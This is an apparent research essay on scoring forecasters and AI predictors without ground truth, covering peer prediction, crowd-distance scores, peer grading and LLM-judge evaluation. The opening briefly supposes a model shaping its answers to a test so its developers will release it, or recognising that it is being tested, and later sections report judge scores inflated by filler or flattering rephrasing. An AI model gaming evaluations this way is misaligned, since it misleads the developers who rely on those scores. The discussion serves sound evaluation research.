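The best reason to care about incentive compatibility even for a predictor that is probably not strategic is that it protects the score if the predictor turns out to be strategic. Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how likely this is and how much measurement quality is lost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a score without incentive compatibility has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy if the predictor ignores the score, but only 0.2 if it tries to raise its score strategically. An incentive-compatible score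 has a correlation of 0.6 in both cases. If $p$ is the probability that the predictor is strategic, the first score has an expected correlation of $0.8 - 0.6p$, so it is the better choice as long as $p$ is below one third. If incentive compatibility doesn't reduce measurement quality, one might as well have it.

Incentive compatibility doesn't protect against imitation or habits left by earlier training, because answers that don't respond to the score won't become more honest when the score changes. It protects against deliberate dishonesty only if the theorem's assumptions hold, including that the predictor has no stake beyond the payment. A model that shapes its answers to a test so that its developers will release it violates that assumption. If the peers are copies of one model, they may also all lie in the same way, which the existence of a truthful equilibrium doesn't rule out.

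An evaluator can partly test whether a model is strategic by asking it the same questions several times with different descriptions of how it will be scored. If the forecasts move toward whatever the description rewards, the model is responding to the score, and an incentive-compatible score may be worth its drawbacks. If the forecasts stay the same, that is weaker evidence that the model is not strategic, since it may have recognised the test.

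## Under what conditions does a score without ground truth track accuracy?

If a predictor's answers don't depend on how we score them, a score is useful as long as it rises with accuracy. For the simplest scores, we can derive when that happens with a few lines of algebra. The conditions mostly concern the reference's errors, which we can't observe while the outcomes are unknown.

### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

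Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$. We count how often she agrees with a peer, who is right with probability $q$ on every question. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If the peer's errors are independent of hers given the correct answer, they agree at the rate

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + a(2q-1).$$

Agreement therefore rises with her accuracy if the peer is right more than half the time, and falls with it if the peer is right less than half the time. With a peer who is right 80% of the time, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time agrees on 74% of questions, and one who is right 70% of the time agrees on 62%. With a peer who is right only 55% of the time, the figures are 54% and 52%. The more accurate forecaster still has the higher rate, but it takes far more questions to detect the difference. The peer doesn't have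 to be better than the forecasters, since any peer who is right more than half the time agrees most often with a forecaster who is never wrong.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, derive this formula and extend it to a pool of $N$ people, because we often don't know whether a particular peer beats chance. They give each person the average of her agreement rates with everyone else. The expected difference between two members of the pool is

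$$(a_j - a_i)\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot(2\bar q - 1),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average accuracy of the other $N-2$ people. So some members can be worse than chance, as long as the others are right more than half the time on average.

One can also use the formula to infer accuracy from agreement. Witkowski and colleagues wanted to know how reliably 30 resolved questions identify the better of two forecasters. They repeatedly drew two separate sets of 30 and found that the same forecaster scored better on both sets 71% of the time. If each set identifies the better forecaster with probability $c$, then $c^2 + (1-c)^2 = 0.71$, so $c$ is either 82% or 18%. Both values give the same agreement rate, so they had to assume that the sets were right more often than not to conclude that $c$ is 82%.

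The formula doesn't contain the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", but that share strongly affects incentives. Suppose that the correct answer is "yes" for 10% of questions, and that everyone is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question. Out of 100 questions, a forecaster will think the answer is "yes" on about 26, including 8 of the 10 where it is "yes" and 18 of the 90 where it is "no". On those 26 questions, her peer says "yes" only about 38% of the time, so she should say "no" if she is paid for agreement.

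*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives a condition under which paying for agreement rewards honesty: whatever impression a participant has, her peer must be most likely to have the same one. If both are right 80% of the time, this holds only when between 20% and 80% of correct answers are "yes". But honest forecasters who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time agree with such a peer on 62%, 68% and 74% of questions, however often the correct answer is "yes". So agreement ranks honest forecasters correctly even when they could earn more by lying.

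A forecaster who lies by always saying "no" agrees with an honest peer 74% of the time, compared with 68% for an honest forecaster. She is also right 90% of the time instead of 80%, because the correct answer is probably "no" even when her impression is "yes". Agreement therefore still tracks the share of correct answers, as the formula implies. But that share is a poor measure of quality when one answer is rare, because someone who always says "no" never identifies the cases where the answer is "yes".

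The peer may also be less reliable on some questions than on others. Kurvers and colleagues call a case "kind" if most people get it right and "wicked" if most get it wrong. Scoring by agreement penalizes accurate forecasters on wicked cases, and rare events are often wicked. Suppose again that 10% of correct answers are "yes", but the peer is right on 95% of the "no" questions and only 40% of the "yes" questions. A forecaster who is right on 90% of both kinds agrees with this peer about 82% of the time. Someone who always says "no" is also right 90% of the time overall, but agrees with the peer about 92% of the time.

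The formula fails when predictors share errors, and *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that no statistic computed from the answers alone can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. Shared errors are also common. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items on which all 32 language models disagreed with the human label. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. In simulations by Kurvers and colleagues, correlated decisions usually weakened the link between agreement and accuracy without removing it, but those simulations didn't include groups whose members are more correlated with one another than with outsiders. If three forecasters copy a source that is right 60% of the time and a fourth is independently right 80% of the time, each copier agrees with the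 others 85% of the time on average, while the more accurate fourth forecaster agrees with them 56% of the time.

### Distance from a reference probability

Now let the forecaster state a probability $p$, let the reference be a probability $c$, such as a crowd average, and let $Y$ be the outcome, 1 or 0. Since $p - Y = (p - c) + (c - Y)$, squaring both sides and averaging over questions gives

$$E(p-Y)^2 = E(p-c)^2 + E(c-Y)^2 + 2E[(p-c)(c-Y)].$$

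The left side is the forecaster's Brier score. On the right, $E(p-c)^2$ is her squared distance from the reference, which we can calculate without knowing any outcomes, and $E(c-Y)^2$ is the reference's own Brier score, which is the same for every forecaster we compare with it on the same questions. The remaining term, the cross term, is negative if her forecasts tend to differ from the reference in the direction of the outcome, and positive if they tend to differ in the opposite direction. Distance ranks forecasters correctly if the cross term is equal for all of them.

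A crowd and an informed forecaster can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose the crowd gives a probability of 50% on every question. The forecaster gives 90% on half of them and 10% on the rest, and events happen exactly as often as she predicts.

| Forecaster | Distance from crowd | Crowd's Brier score | Cross term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the crowd | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
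| Says 90% or 10% at random | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Informed, but with every forecast reversed | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The copyist has a perfect distance of zero, although the informed forecaster has a much better Brier score. Distance also doesn't distinguish the informed forecaster from someone who picks extreme numbers at random.

The informed forecaster's case is an example of a general rule. Suppose a forecaster knows everything that the reference reflects, and more, and states the correct probability given what she knows. When she says 90% and the crowd says 50%, the crowd is too low by 40 points on average, which is exactly her departure from it. Her cross term is therefore minus twice her distance, and

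$$\text{her Brier score} = \text{the reference's Brier score} - \text{her distance from it}.$$

Among forecasters like this, the one furthest from the reference is the most accurate. If the reference is instead the correct probability given everything the forecasters know, the cross term is zero for all of them. Each forecaster's Brier score is then the reference's score plus her distance from the reference, so the closest forecaster is the most accurate.

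Distance is thus a good score for forecasters who know less than the reference, but not for those who know more. When developers test successive versions of a model by their distance from a fixed crowd, the score improves while the model is catching up with the crowd. After that, further learning moves the model's forecasts away from the crowd's, so its score gets worse as its forecasts get better. A model that forecasts better than any available crowd would be especially valuable on questions nobody can check, but this score would rank it below a copy of the crowd.

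A crowd's average forecast can be too cautious a reference even when the crowd as a whole has plenty of information. Witkowski and colleagues explain why with a coin that comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Each forecaster flips it once in private and then predicts a public flip. Someone who saw heads should say 68%, and someone who saw tails should say 32%. If the coin favours heads, a large crowd's average forecast is about 61%, although its pooled flips would show that the right answer is 80%.

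An expert who knows which way the coin leans has a Brier score of 0.16, while a member of that crowd has a score of about 0.22. The expert's distance from the crowd average is 0.037 and the crowd member's is 0.021, so distance wrongly ranks the crowd member first. The adjustment that Witkowski and colleagues use pushes the average away from 50%, from 61% to about 71%. The expert's distance is then 0.009 and the crowd member's is 0.030, which correctly ranks the expert first. The best size of push depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and if they had all watched the same flip, the average would need no push.

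Witkowski and colleagues also prove exactly when squared distance from the reference is a strictly proper score. The reference must be unbiased, meaning that on questions where the true probability is 70%, it must average 70%, though it can be wrong on every question. If its errors are also unrelated to the forecasters' errors, each forecaster's expected squared distance from the reference is her squared error from the true probability plus the variance of the reference's errors. That variance is the same for everyone, so the ranking is correct. The requirement that errors be unrelated excludes a forecaster who copies the reference, because she copies its errors too.

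The outcome itself is an unbiased reference of this kind, since it averages 0.7 on questions with a 70% chance, but it is very noisy because it is always 0 or 1. Suppose every question has a true probability of 70%, one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The better forecaster needs about 230 questions to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead if we score both against outcomes, but only 11 if we score them against an unbiased reference that is 60% on half the questions and 80% on the other half. A crowd average can therefore be a more reliable reference than the outcome, as in the simulations of *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*.

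An unbiased reference also has to be paired with the right measure of error. One example is forecasting volatility, which is how much a share price is liable to move. Nobody observes the true variance of a day's return, even afterwards, but the square of the actual return equals it on average. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) shows that squared error against this stand-in ranks forecasts correctly, although it makes all of them look worse than they are. Some researchers compared square roots instead, because they worried that a few extreme days would dominate the results. If returns follow a bell curve, the forecast that does best on that measure is only 64% of the true variance. Other common measures favour forecasts from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it. Squared error works because it is minimised by forecasting the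 average, and the stand-in is correct on average. Absolute error is minimised by forecasting the median, so it needs a reference whose median is correct.

Finally, the reference's own Brier score cancels out only if every predictor is scored against the same reference. *HealDA* (2026) shows how much this can matter in weather forecasting. HealDA is an AI system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere from raw observations, and forecasting models use such estimates as their starting point. Weather centres commonly score a forecast against their own later estimate of the weather. HealDA's humidity estimates are smoother than those in ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, which makes them easier to forecast. When the researchers scored three forecasting systems against HealDA's humidity estimates instead of ERA5's, all three seemed to gain 12 to 24 hours, meaning that their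 forecasts scored as well as forecasts made that much closer to the event. Judged against ERA5, the forecasts that started from HealDA were about 18 hours behind the others.

The effect disappeared for the height of pressure surfaces, where HealDA's estimates are not smoother than ERA5's. The researchers also describe an extreme case in which the forecast and the reference are both just the long-run average for the time of year, so the forecast gets a perfect score but provides no new information. They recommend comparing systems against one fixed reference that doesn't come from machine learning. The same problem can arise when we score each language model against its own other answers, because a model with blander answers has an easier target.

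### Correcting for the reference's errors

If we know how often the reference is wrong, we can correct for it. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, score a forecast against a peer's yes-or-no report and adjust the penalty. Let $B_1$ be the Brier penalty that a forecast would get if the answer were "yes" and $B_0$ the penalty if it were "no". If the peer is wrong with probability $e$ either way and says "yes", the corrected penalty is

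$$\frac{(1-e)B_1 - e\,B_0}{1-2e},$$

and if the peer says "no", $B_1$ and $B_0$ change places. (A longer version allows different error rates for the two answers.)

Suppose a forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 90% and her peer is right 80% of the time. The Brier penalty is 0.01 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". The corrected penalty is −0.257 if the peer says "yes" and 1.077 if the peer says "no". If the correct answer is "yes", the peer says so 80% of the time, and the average corrected penalty is 0.01, the same as if we had known the answer. The forecaster therefore loses nothing on average by knowing more than her peer. The correction does add noise, because the gap between the two possible penalties is 1.7 times as large as the gap between the Brier penalties with this peer, and ten times as large with a peer who is right 55% of the time.

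Liu and colleagues also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any correct answers. They turn each peer's probability into a yes-or-no report by a random draw, so that a forecast of 70% becomes "yes" 70% of the time. They then measure how often one peer says "yes", how often two peers both do and how often three all do. In the example where 10% of correct answers are "yes" and everyone is right 80% of the time, these frequencies are 26%, 10% and about 5.8%. The three frequencies give three equations, enough to solve for the share of correct answers that are "yes" and the two error rates. Liu and colleagues prove that looking at four or more peers at once adds no further information.

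The equations have two solutions, though. The same frequencies would arise if 90% of correct answers were "yes" and everyone were wrong 80% of the time. To choose between the solutions, the evaluator needs to know whether more than half of the correct answers are "yes". That is often easy to tell, but the method fails if the share is exactly half.

The method also needs many similar questions, and the peers' errors must be independent given the correct answer. If the peers share errors, the method treats some of their agreement on false claims as evidence that the claims are true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that an older estimate of this type can therefore put the maximum rate of false agreement below the measured rate.

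### What each kind of score can detect

A score may track accuracy in one group of forecasters but miss a fault that is common in another. The table shows which faults each kind of score can detect, assuming that the peers or crowd usually lean toward the correct answer.

| Fault | Agreement | Distance from a crowd | Mutual information | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | No | Yes | No | Not reliably |
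| Every answer reversed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same base-rate answer every time | Only if neither answer is rare | Only if the crowd is not too cautious | Yes | No |
| Contradictory answers to related questions | Not reliably | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes |
| A mistake shared with the reference | No | No | No | No |

Mutual information does well in the cases where distance from the crowd does worst, such as when the crowd is only slightly informed. Suppose the crowd says 55% when the true probability is 90%, and 45% when it is 10%. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities has a squared distance of 0.1225 from this crowd, and one who always says 50% has a squared distance of only 0.0025. Mutual information still ranks the informed forecaster first, because the crowd's answers can be predicted exactly from that forecaster's answers, while constant answers share no information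 with the crowd's.

The weakness of mutual information is that it doesn't change when answers are relabelled one-to-one, so a source who is usually wrong can score as high as one who is usually right. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), estimates from a limited sample have the same weakness. If the answers are probabilities, relabelling every 90% as 60% and every 10% as 40% doubles the informed forecaster's Brier score, from 0.09 to 0.18, but doesn't change the mutual information.

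A score's failure to detect miscalibration matters less if some similar questions have resolved. If those show that events happen 90% of the time when a forecaster says 60%, an evaluator can read her later 60% forecasts as 90%. This correction would not help with a forecaster who says 50% to everything, because her answers contain no information. But someone who wants to use a model's probabilities without correcting them needs a score that can detect miscalibration.

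Coherence belongs in a different category from the other scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to find skilled forecasters, uses the term "intersubjective" for scores that compare a forecaster with her peers. It lists coherence separately, with habits such as how often a forecaster updates. A coherence score doesn't compare a forecaster with a crowd, so it doesn't penalise her for knowing more than the crowd does.

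A score without ground truth can prove that a forecaster is wrong, but it gives only a minimum size for the error. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the chances that a share's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges and 81.67% to the two combined, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone betting against these numbers could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked. The same figure measures how incoherent the answers are, because moving each of them by 1.1 percentage points would remove the contradiction. True probabilities are always coherent, so at least one of the three answers must be off by 1.1 points or more.

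Asking more questions can raise this minimum but never lower it, so two models' coherence is comparable only if they answered the same questions. There is no corresponding maximum. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, no matter what other questions one asks.

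## Do the scores best protected against lying also measure quality best?

Algebra can show when a score should track accuracy, but finding out which of several scores does so best when data are scarce and people are careless requires trying them all on the same reports. Burrell and Schoenebeck did this for peer grading. They tested how well each scheme measured the quality of honest grading and, separately, how much a student could gain by gaming it.

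They call the first property measurement integrity. The measurement may be coarse, so that payments only separate the better half of the graders from the worse half, or fine enough to rank all the graders or even show how far apart they are.

### Grading the graders

The researchers simulated classes of 500 students in which each student grades four submissions per assignment. Every submission has a true score from 0 to 10, with an average of 7. A student's impression of a submission is a noisy version of its true score, and more effort makes it less noisy. Each student also has a bias, typically about a point, toward generous or harsh grades. The researchers measured accuracy by the squared distance between a student's grades and the true scores. They simulated 50 semesters for each number of assignments from 1 to 15.

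They also used 10,857 real grades that students gave one another over four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. They took each submission's final grade as its true score. Some final grades came from instructors and others from an algorithm that combined instructors' and students' grades, so the true scores leaned somewhat toward the students' own consensus.

The simplest scheme penalises a student by the squared distance between her grade and the average of the four grades for that submission. Output agreement, another simple baseline, rewards her when her grade exactly matches a peer's. The other schemes come from the theory of peer prediction. The peer truth serum also rewards matches, but gives more when the matching grade is uncommon. A mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu rewards pairs of grades that occur more often on the same submission than on different ones.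 The researchers tried four versions of it, each with a different measure of shared information, including mutual information.

They then added a statistical model of the graders to the distance scheme and to Schoenebeck and Yu's information-based mechanism. The model estimates each submission's true score and each student's bias from the grades alone, so the distance scheme can compare a bias-corrected grade with the estimated true score. The model also helps the information-based mechanism, which otherwise has to estimate the frequencies of 121 possible pairs of grades from a single class.

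### Which payments tracked accuracy?

When students graded honestly, the two distance schemes measured accuracy best. In long simulated semesters, their payments correlated almost perfectly with accuracy. In their published forms, none of the peer prediction mechanisms beat even output agreement. With the statistical model, two of the four information-based versions mostly beat it, including the one that uses mutual information.

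The same five schemes had the highest average rank correlations with accuracy on the real grades. Corrected distance came first and plain distance second. Output agreement and the two improved information-based versions followed, too close together to rank.

Kong's determinant mechanism has the strongest guarantee, since honesty is the best strategy whatever the other students do. But with 11 possible grades and four submissions per student, it gives everyone a score of zero. The researchers had to reduce the grades to two categories and regroup the students to get nonzero scores, and the mechanism still measured quality worse than output agreement.

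This is probably partly because the published mechanisms treat grades as unordered labels, so an 8 is no closer to a 9 than to a 2. Distance uses the order directly, and the statistical model adds it to the information-based mechanism. Output agreement also ignores the order, but it doesn't have to estimate anything from scarce data.

### Which payments could students game?

To test for gaming, the researchers simulated classes of 100 in which between 10 and 90 students followed some strategy. They then switched one honest student to the same strategy and recorded how many places she gained or lost in the ranking. Under the distance schemes, she gained places by hedging, which means moving every grade halfway toward the class average, however many others did it. Giving everyone a 10 worked well under most schemes once most other students did the same. Under the mutual-information mechanism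 that used the statistical model, no strategy gained places on average. It measured accuracy less well than the distance schemes but better than the mechanisms without the statistical model, though not always better than output agreement.

The researchers also tried several new schemes, including a corrected distance score with a small bonus for grades far from the average. None significantly improved the trade-off between measuring well and resisting gaming.

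The theorems did not reliably predict even which scores could be gamed. On the real grades, students could gain by gaming three of the four information-based versions without the statistical model, although honesty is in theory approximately the best strategy under all four. The peer truth serum has a weaker guarantee, yet it resisted most of the strategies. The stronger guarantee depends on accurate estimates of how often each pair of grades occurs, and one class provides too few grades to estimate these frequencies well.

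Some of the trade-off comes from how the study defines honesty. An honest student reports her raw impression, even though an impression of 10 in a class that averages 7 is probably too high. For an unbiased student who makes as little effort as possible, the simulation's settings imply an average squared error of about 1.9 if she reports her impressions and about 1.0 if she hedges. So the distance schemes reward hedging partly because it makes careless grades more accurate. A good probability forecast already takes the base rate into account in this way. But forecasters would still have an incentive under these schemes to move toward the consensus even when their own evidence is better.

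### Scores for text

Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison of scores that rate a text against a reference text. Their seven datasets cover reviews, summaries and answers to questions, and four include numerical human ratings of quality. They calculated how each score correlated with those ratings. They also made texts worse, for example by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether the score fell. Finally, they tried to inflate the score without adding information, by appending empty filler, rephrasing the text or making its claims sound stronger. Not every change suited every dataset, so they ran 37 tests with worsened texts and 30 tests of inflation.

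Some scores come from a language model judging the text against the reference. Others estimate mutual information or a related quantity. Reference likelihood measures how much the text raises the probability a language model assigns to the reference. Whole-text matching takes a language model's answer to whether the text and the reference describe the same item, then subtracts its answer for an unrelated reference. Statement matching, which the researchers devised, splits each reference into single claims and measures the share the text supports, minus the share it supports in unrelated references. A text that supports 70% of the claims in its own reference and 10% of those in unrelated ones scores 0.6.

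| Score | Reviews, set 1 | Reviews, set 2 | Summaries | Medical answers | Lost content missed (of 37) | Score inflated (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
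| Reference likelihood | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| Whole-text matching | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement matching | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

The four middle columns give correlations with human ratings. The judges' scores had the highest correlations overall but were by far the easiest to inflate. Some increases were small, such as the quarter of a standard deviation that rephrasing conference reviews added to Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores. But rewriting reviews in more favourable terms raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. The design of the score matters more here than the underlying model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inflated scores in 20 tests as a judge and in none when it only checked statements.

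The zeros in the last column need careful interpretation, because a score passes a test of inflation unless it rises significantly. A score that gave every text the same number would pass all 30 of these tests and miss all 37 losses of content. Whole-text matching partly resembles such a score, since it missed 15 losses and barely correlated with human ratings on one set of reviews. Statement matching has a more impressive result because it detected 34 of the 37 losses.

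One of the tests for lost content is also debatable. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write new texts from limited context, such as the question alone, and counted a scoring method as failing if its score didn't fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the new medical answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. The researchers think it was rewarding plausible but superficial text. But a capable model can often answer a medical question without further context, so some of the new answers may have been better.

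The data-processing inequality applies to true mutual information, but a poor estimate of it can rank texts backwards. The study included 12 ways of estimating mutual information or a closely related quantity that obeys the same inequality. On the second set of reviews, the correlations between these estimates and human ratings ranged from −0.40 to 0.48.

### Effort is different from lying

Good incentives and good measurement do coincide in one respect. Incentives can both discourage lying and encourage effort, and in *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study only effort. They assume everyone reports honestly and ask how much it costs to make people work hard.

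In their simplest example, two workers compete for a prize that goes to whoever gets the higher score. The quality of a worker's reports is her effort plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Her score is that quality plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The correlation between score and quality is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

If the cost of effort is its square, the prize needed to make both workers choose effort $\xi$ is

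$$4\xi\sqrt{\pi(\sigma^2+1)},$$

provided that this covers their costs. The prize is inversely proportional to the correlation. When $\sigma$ is 1, the correlation is 0.71 and an effort of 1 requires a prize of about 10. When $\sigma$ is 3, the correlation is 0.32 and the prize is about 22. A score that measures quality badly has to offer more money, because working harder does less to improve a worker's chance of winning.

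A score's sensitivity is how much the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. The general theorem is that sensitivity and measurement integrity are linearly related if quality and scores follow bell curves and there are very many participants. Spot-check equivalence puts both on a common scale, the share of answers that one would have to check against the truth to do as well as the score does. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which peer prediction was about as sensitive as checking 20% of answers, as long as people made a reasonable effort.

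Burrell and Schoenebeck found a conflict between measuring quality and preventing lies, but a score that measures honest reports well also tends to motivate effort with small payments. A non-strategic predictor doesn't respond to incentives for honesty or effort. The theorem may still be useful for evaluating it, because one can estimate sensitivity without knowing any correct answers. The method replaces some of a participant's answers with random ones and compares the drop in her score with the usual spread of scores. In simulations, this gave similar results to a method that used the correct answers.

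An evaluator could do the same with a model's forecasts, but only if random answers are worse. Two predictors that share a misconception might each be right 20% of the time and agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. Replacing all of one predictor's answers with coin tosses raises its accuracy to 50% but lowers agreement to 50%. The evaluator would take the fall in agreement as evidence that the score works.

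### From grades and texts to probabilities

Researchers who study expert judgment make a similar distinction even when they know the outcomes. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of an expert who assigns a 50% chance of heads to each of 100 coin tosses. Under the familiar proper scoring rules, she gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be strong evidence that she was wrong about the coin.

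*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) compares two rain forecasters over 1,000 days. Both use each of ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as she says. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at each probability below 50% and on 99% of the days at each one above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated, yet her Brier score is better, at 0.0875 against 0.1675 for the first. Nane and Cooke conclude that such scores are not generally fit for evaluating experts.

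That conclusion depends on what one wants from an expert. The second forecaster nearly always knows whether it will rain, so the Brier score correctly ranks her higher if discrimination matters more than calibration. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* stresses that strictly proper rules reward greater expertise as well as honesty. An evaluator has to decide which kind of quality matters before asking whether a score computed without ground truth measures it.

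The grading simulations also favor schemes that score students by their distance from a consensus. Students' errors are independent, their biases average out, and no student knows much more than her peers put together. Burrell and Schoenebeck mention that real students might all judge by superficial features such as typos, but they don't model this. Forecasters often share evidence, and one who knows more than the crowd can get a worse distance score than someone who copies it. That the distance schemes work well in grading is therefore only weak evidence that they would rank strong forecasters correctly.

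The text results have a different limitation because they were judged against human ratings. A judge can match those ratings by favoring the writing people like, which doesn't help when the output is only a probability. Statement matching also has no direct equivalent for probabilities. The closest method is to group forecasts into categories and estimate mutual information from them, but that score doesn't detect miscalibration, and finer categories need more data.

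### Choosing a score for a predictor with no stake

In Burrell and Schoenebeck's honest classes, replacing the distance schemes with a mechanism better protected against lying only made the measurement worse. An evaluator scoring a non-strategic predictor should therefore choose the score that measured accuracy best on similar predictors and questions.

The tests for gaming are still useful because a habit can affect a score in the same way as a deliberate strategy. One language model may write more favourable reviews than another because of how its developers trained it. A judge that rewards favourable wording will then rank the first model too high, even though neither model is trying to raise its score. Checking the judge's correlation with human ratings may not reveal this problem if the test texts are all similar in tone.

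Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes in which some students hedged, and checked how well the payments ranked students by effort. With 40 hedgers in a class of 100, one of the information-based versions with the statistical model arguably overtook corrected distance. The payments would have been the same if those 40 students had hedged out of habit rather than strategy.

For probabilities, an evaluator can run this kind of test on resolved questions. For example, they can move a model's forecasts partway toward the crowd average and compare the change in the score being tested with the change in the Brier score. If the tested score improves while the Brier score gets worse, the tested score will also favour any predictor that naturally stays close to the crowd.

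## How closely have such scores followed the measured accuracy of forecasters?

Forecasting tournaments make it possible to check scores without knowing the true probabilities, because their questions eventually resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between people's accuracy and other measures, such as their intelligence and the length of their written explanations. The median correlation was only 0.23, but scores based on other forecasters' answers correlated with accuracy much more strongly.

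### Distance from the crowd

In one study, 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. The squared distance between a person's forecasts and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.66 with that person's Brier score on the same questions. When the researchers calculated distance on some questions and accuracy on the rest, the correlation fell to 0.44. Kurvers and colleagues had found rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 between accuracy and scores that count agreement on yes-or-no answers, with both measured on the same questions.

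Calculating both scores on the same questions raises their correlation, because one wild forecast worsens both. The lower correlation, from different questions, is the relevant one for finding skilled people, while the higher one is relevant for judging whose answers to a particular set of questions were better.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also ran their own analysis of 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, a four-year tournament on geopolitics and economics. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and correlated measures from one half with Brier scores on the other, after adjusting for question difficulty.

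| Measure | Size of correlation with accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.74 |
| Distance from the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Distance from the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Average size of a person's updates | 0.45 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.60 means that, of two people, the one with the better distance score is also the more accurate about 70% of the time. For past Brier scores, the figure is about 77%. Neither figure can reach 100%, because luck affects accuracy on any limited set of questions. If luck on the two halves is independent, the correlation with a person's long-run accuracy is $\sqrt{0.74}$, or about 0.86, for the Brier score on one half and 0.60/0.86, or about 0.70, for the distance score.

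These forecasters competed on a leaderboard of Brier scores, and nobody rewarded them for staying close to the crowd. They resembled a non-strategic predictor in that the distance score did not influence their forecasts. The correlations might have been lower if they had been trying to guess the crowd average.

The study of 175 people found that distance from the crowd was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones, as expected from a score that penalises people for knowing more than the crowd. The Good Judgment data also fit this explanation. Among people equally far from the crowd, those whose first forecasts were closer to 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate, which suggests that the crowd average was too cautious even though Atanasov and Himmelstein had already moved it away from 50%. They say a larger adjustment might have removed the effect.

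Scoring forecasters by their distance from the crowd may work better when few questions have resolved. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes on the order of 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a study in which 894 people made forecasts and predicted other people's forecasts. Scores against the crowd captured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores against outcomes did. In the Good Judgment data, by contrast, past Brier scores were the better guide. Both results can be right, because the noise in outcomes averages out over many questions, while a crowd's systematic errors remain.

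People who are good at predicting others' forecasts also seem to forecast well themselves. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked participants for their own forecasts and then for what they thought an average forecaster and a superforecaster (someone the Good Judgment Project selected for exceptional accuracy) would say. They found a strong connection between how accurately participants predicted others' forecasts and how accurate their own forecasts were.

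### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast well when their reward depends on other people's forecasts. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID vaccinations, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In one group, the prizes went to the most accurate people. In another, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the researchers chose the winners by lottery.

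The table gives squared errors, so lower numbers are better. The errors are scaled so that the lottery group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | People | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Prizes for closeness to the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 |

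The accuracy group and the panel group, which both had to earn their prizes, did significantly better than the lottery group and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.40). But the experiment can't rule out a moderate loss of accuracy from using the panel. The panel group's mean improved on the lottery group's by only two thirds as much as the accuracy group's did, and each mean has a standard error of about 0.05.

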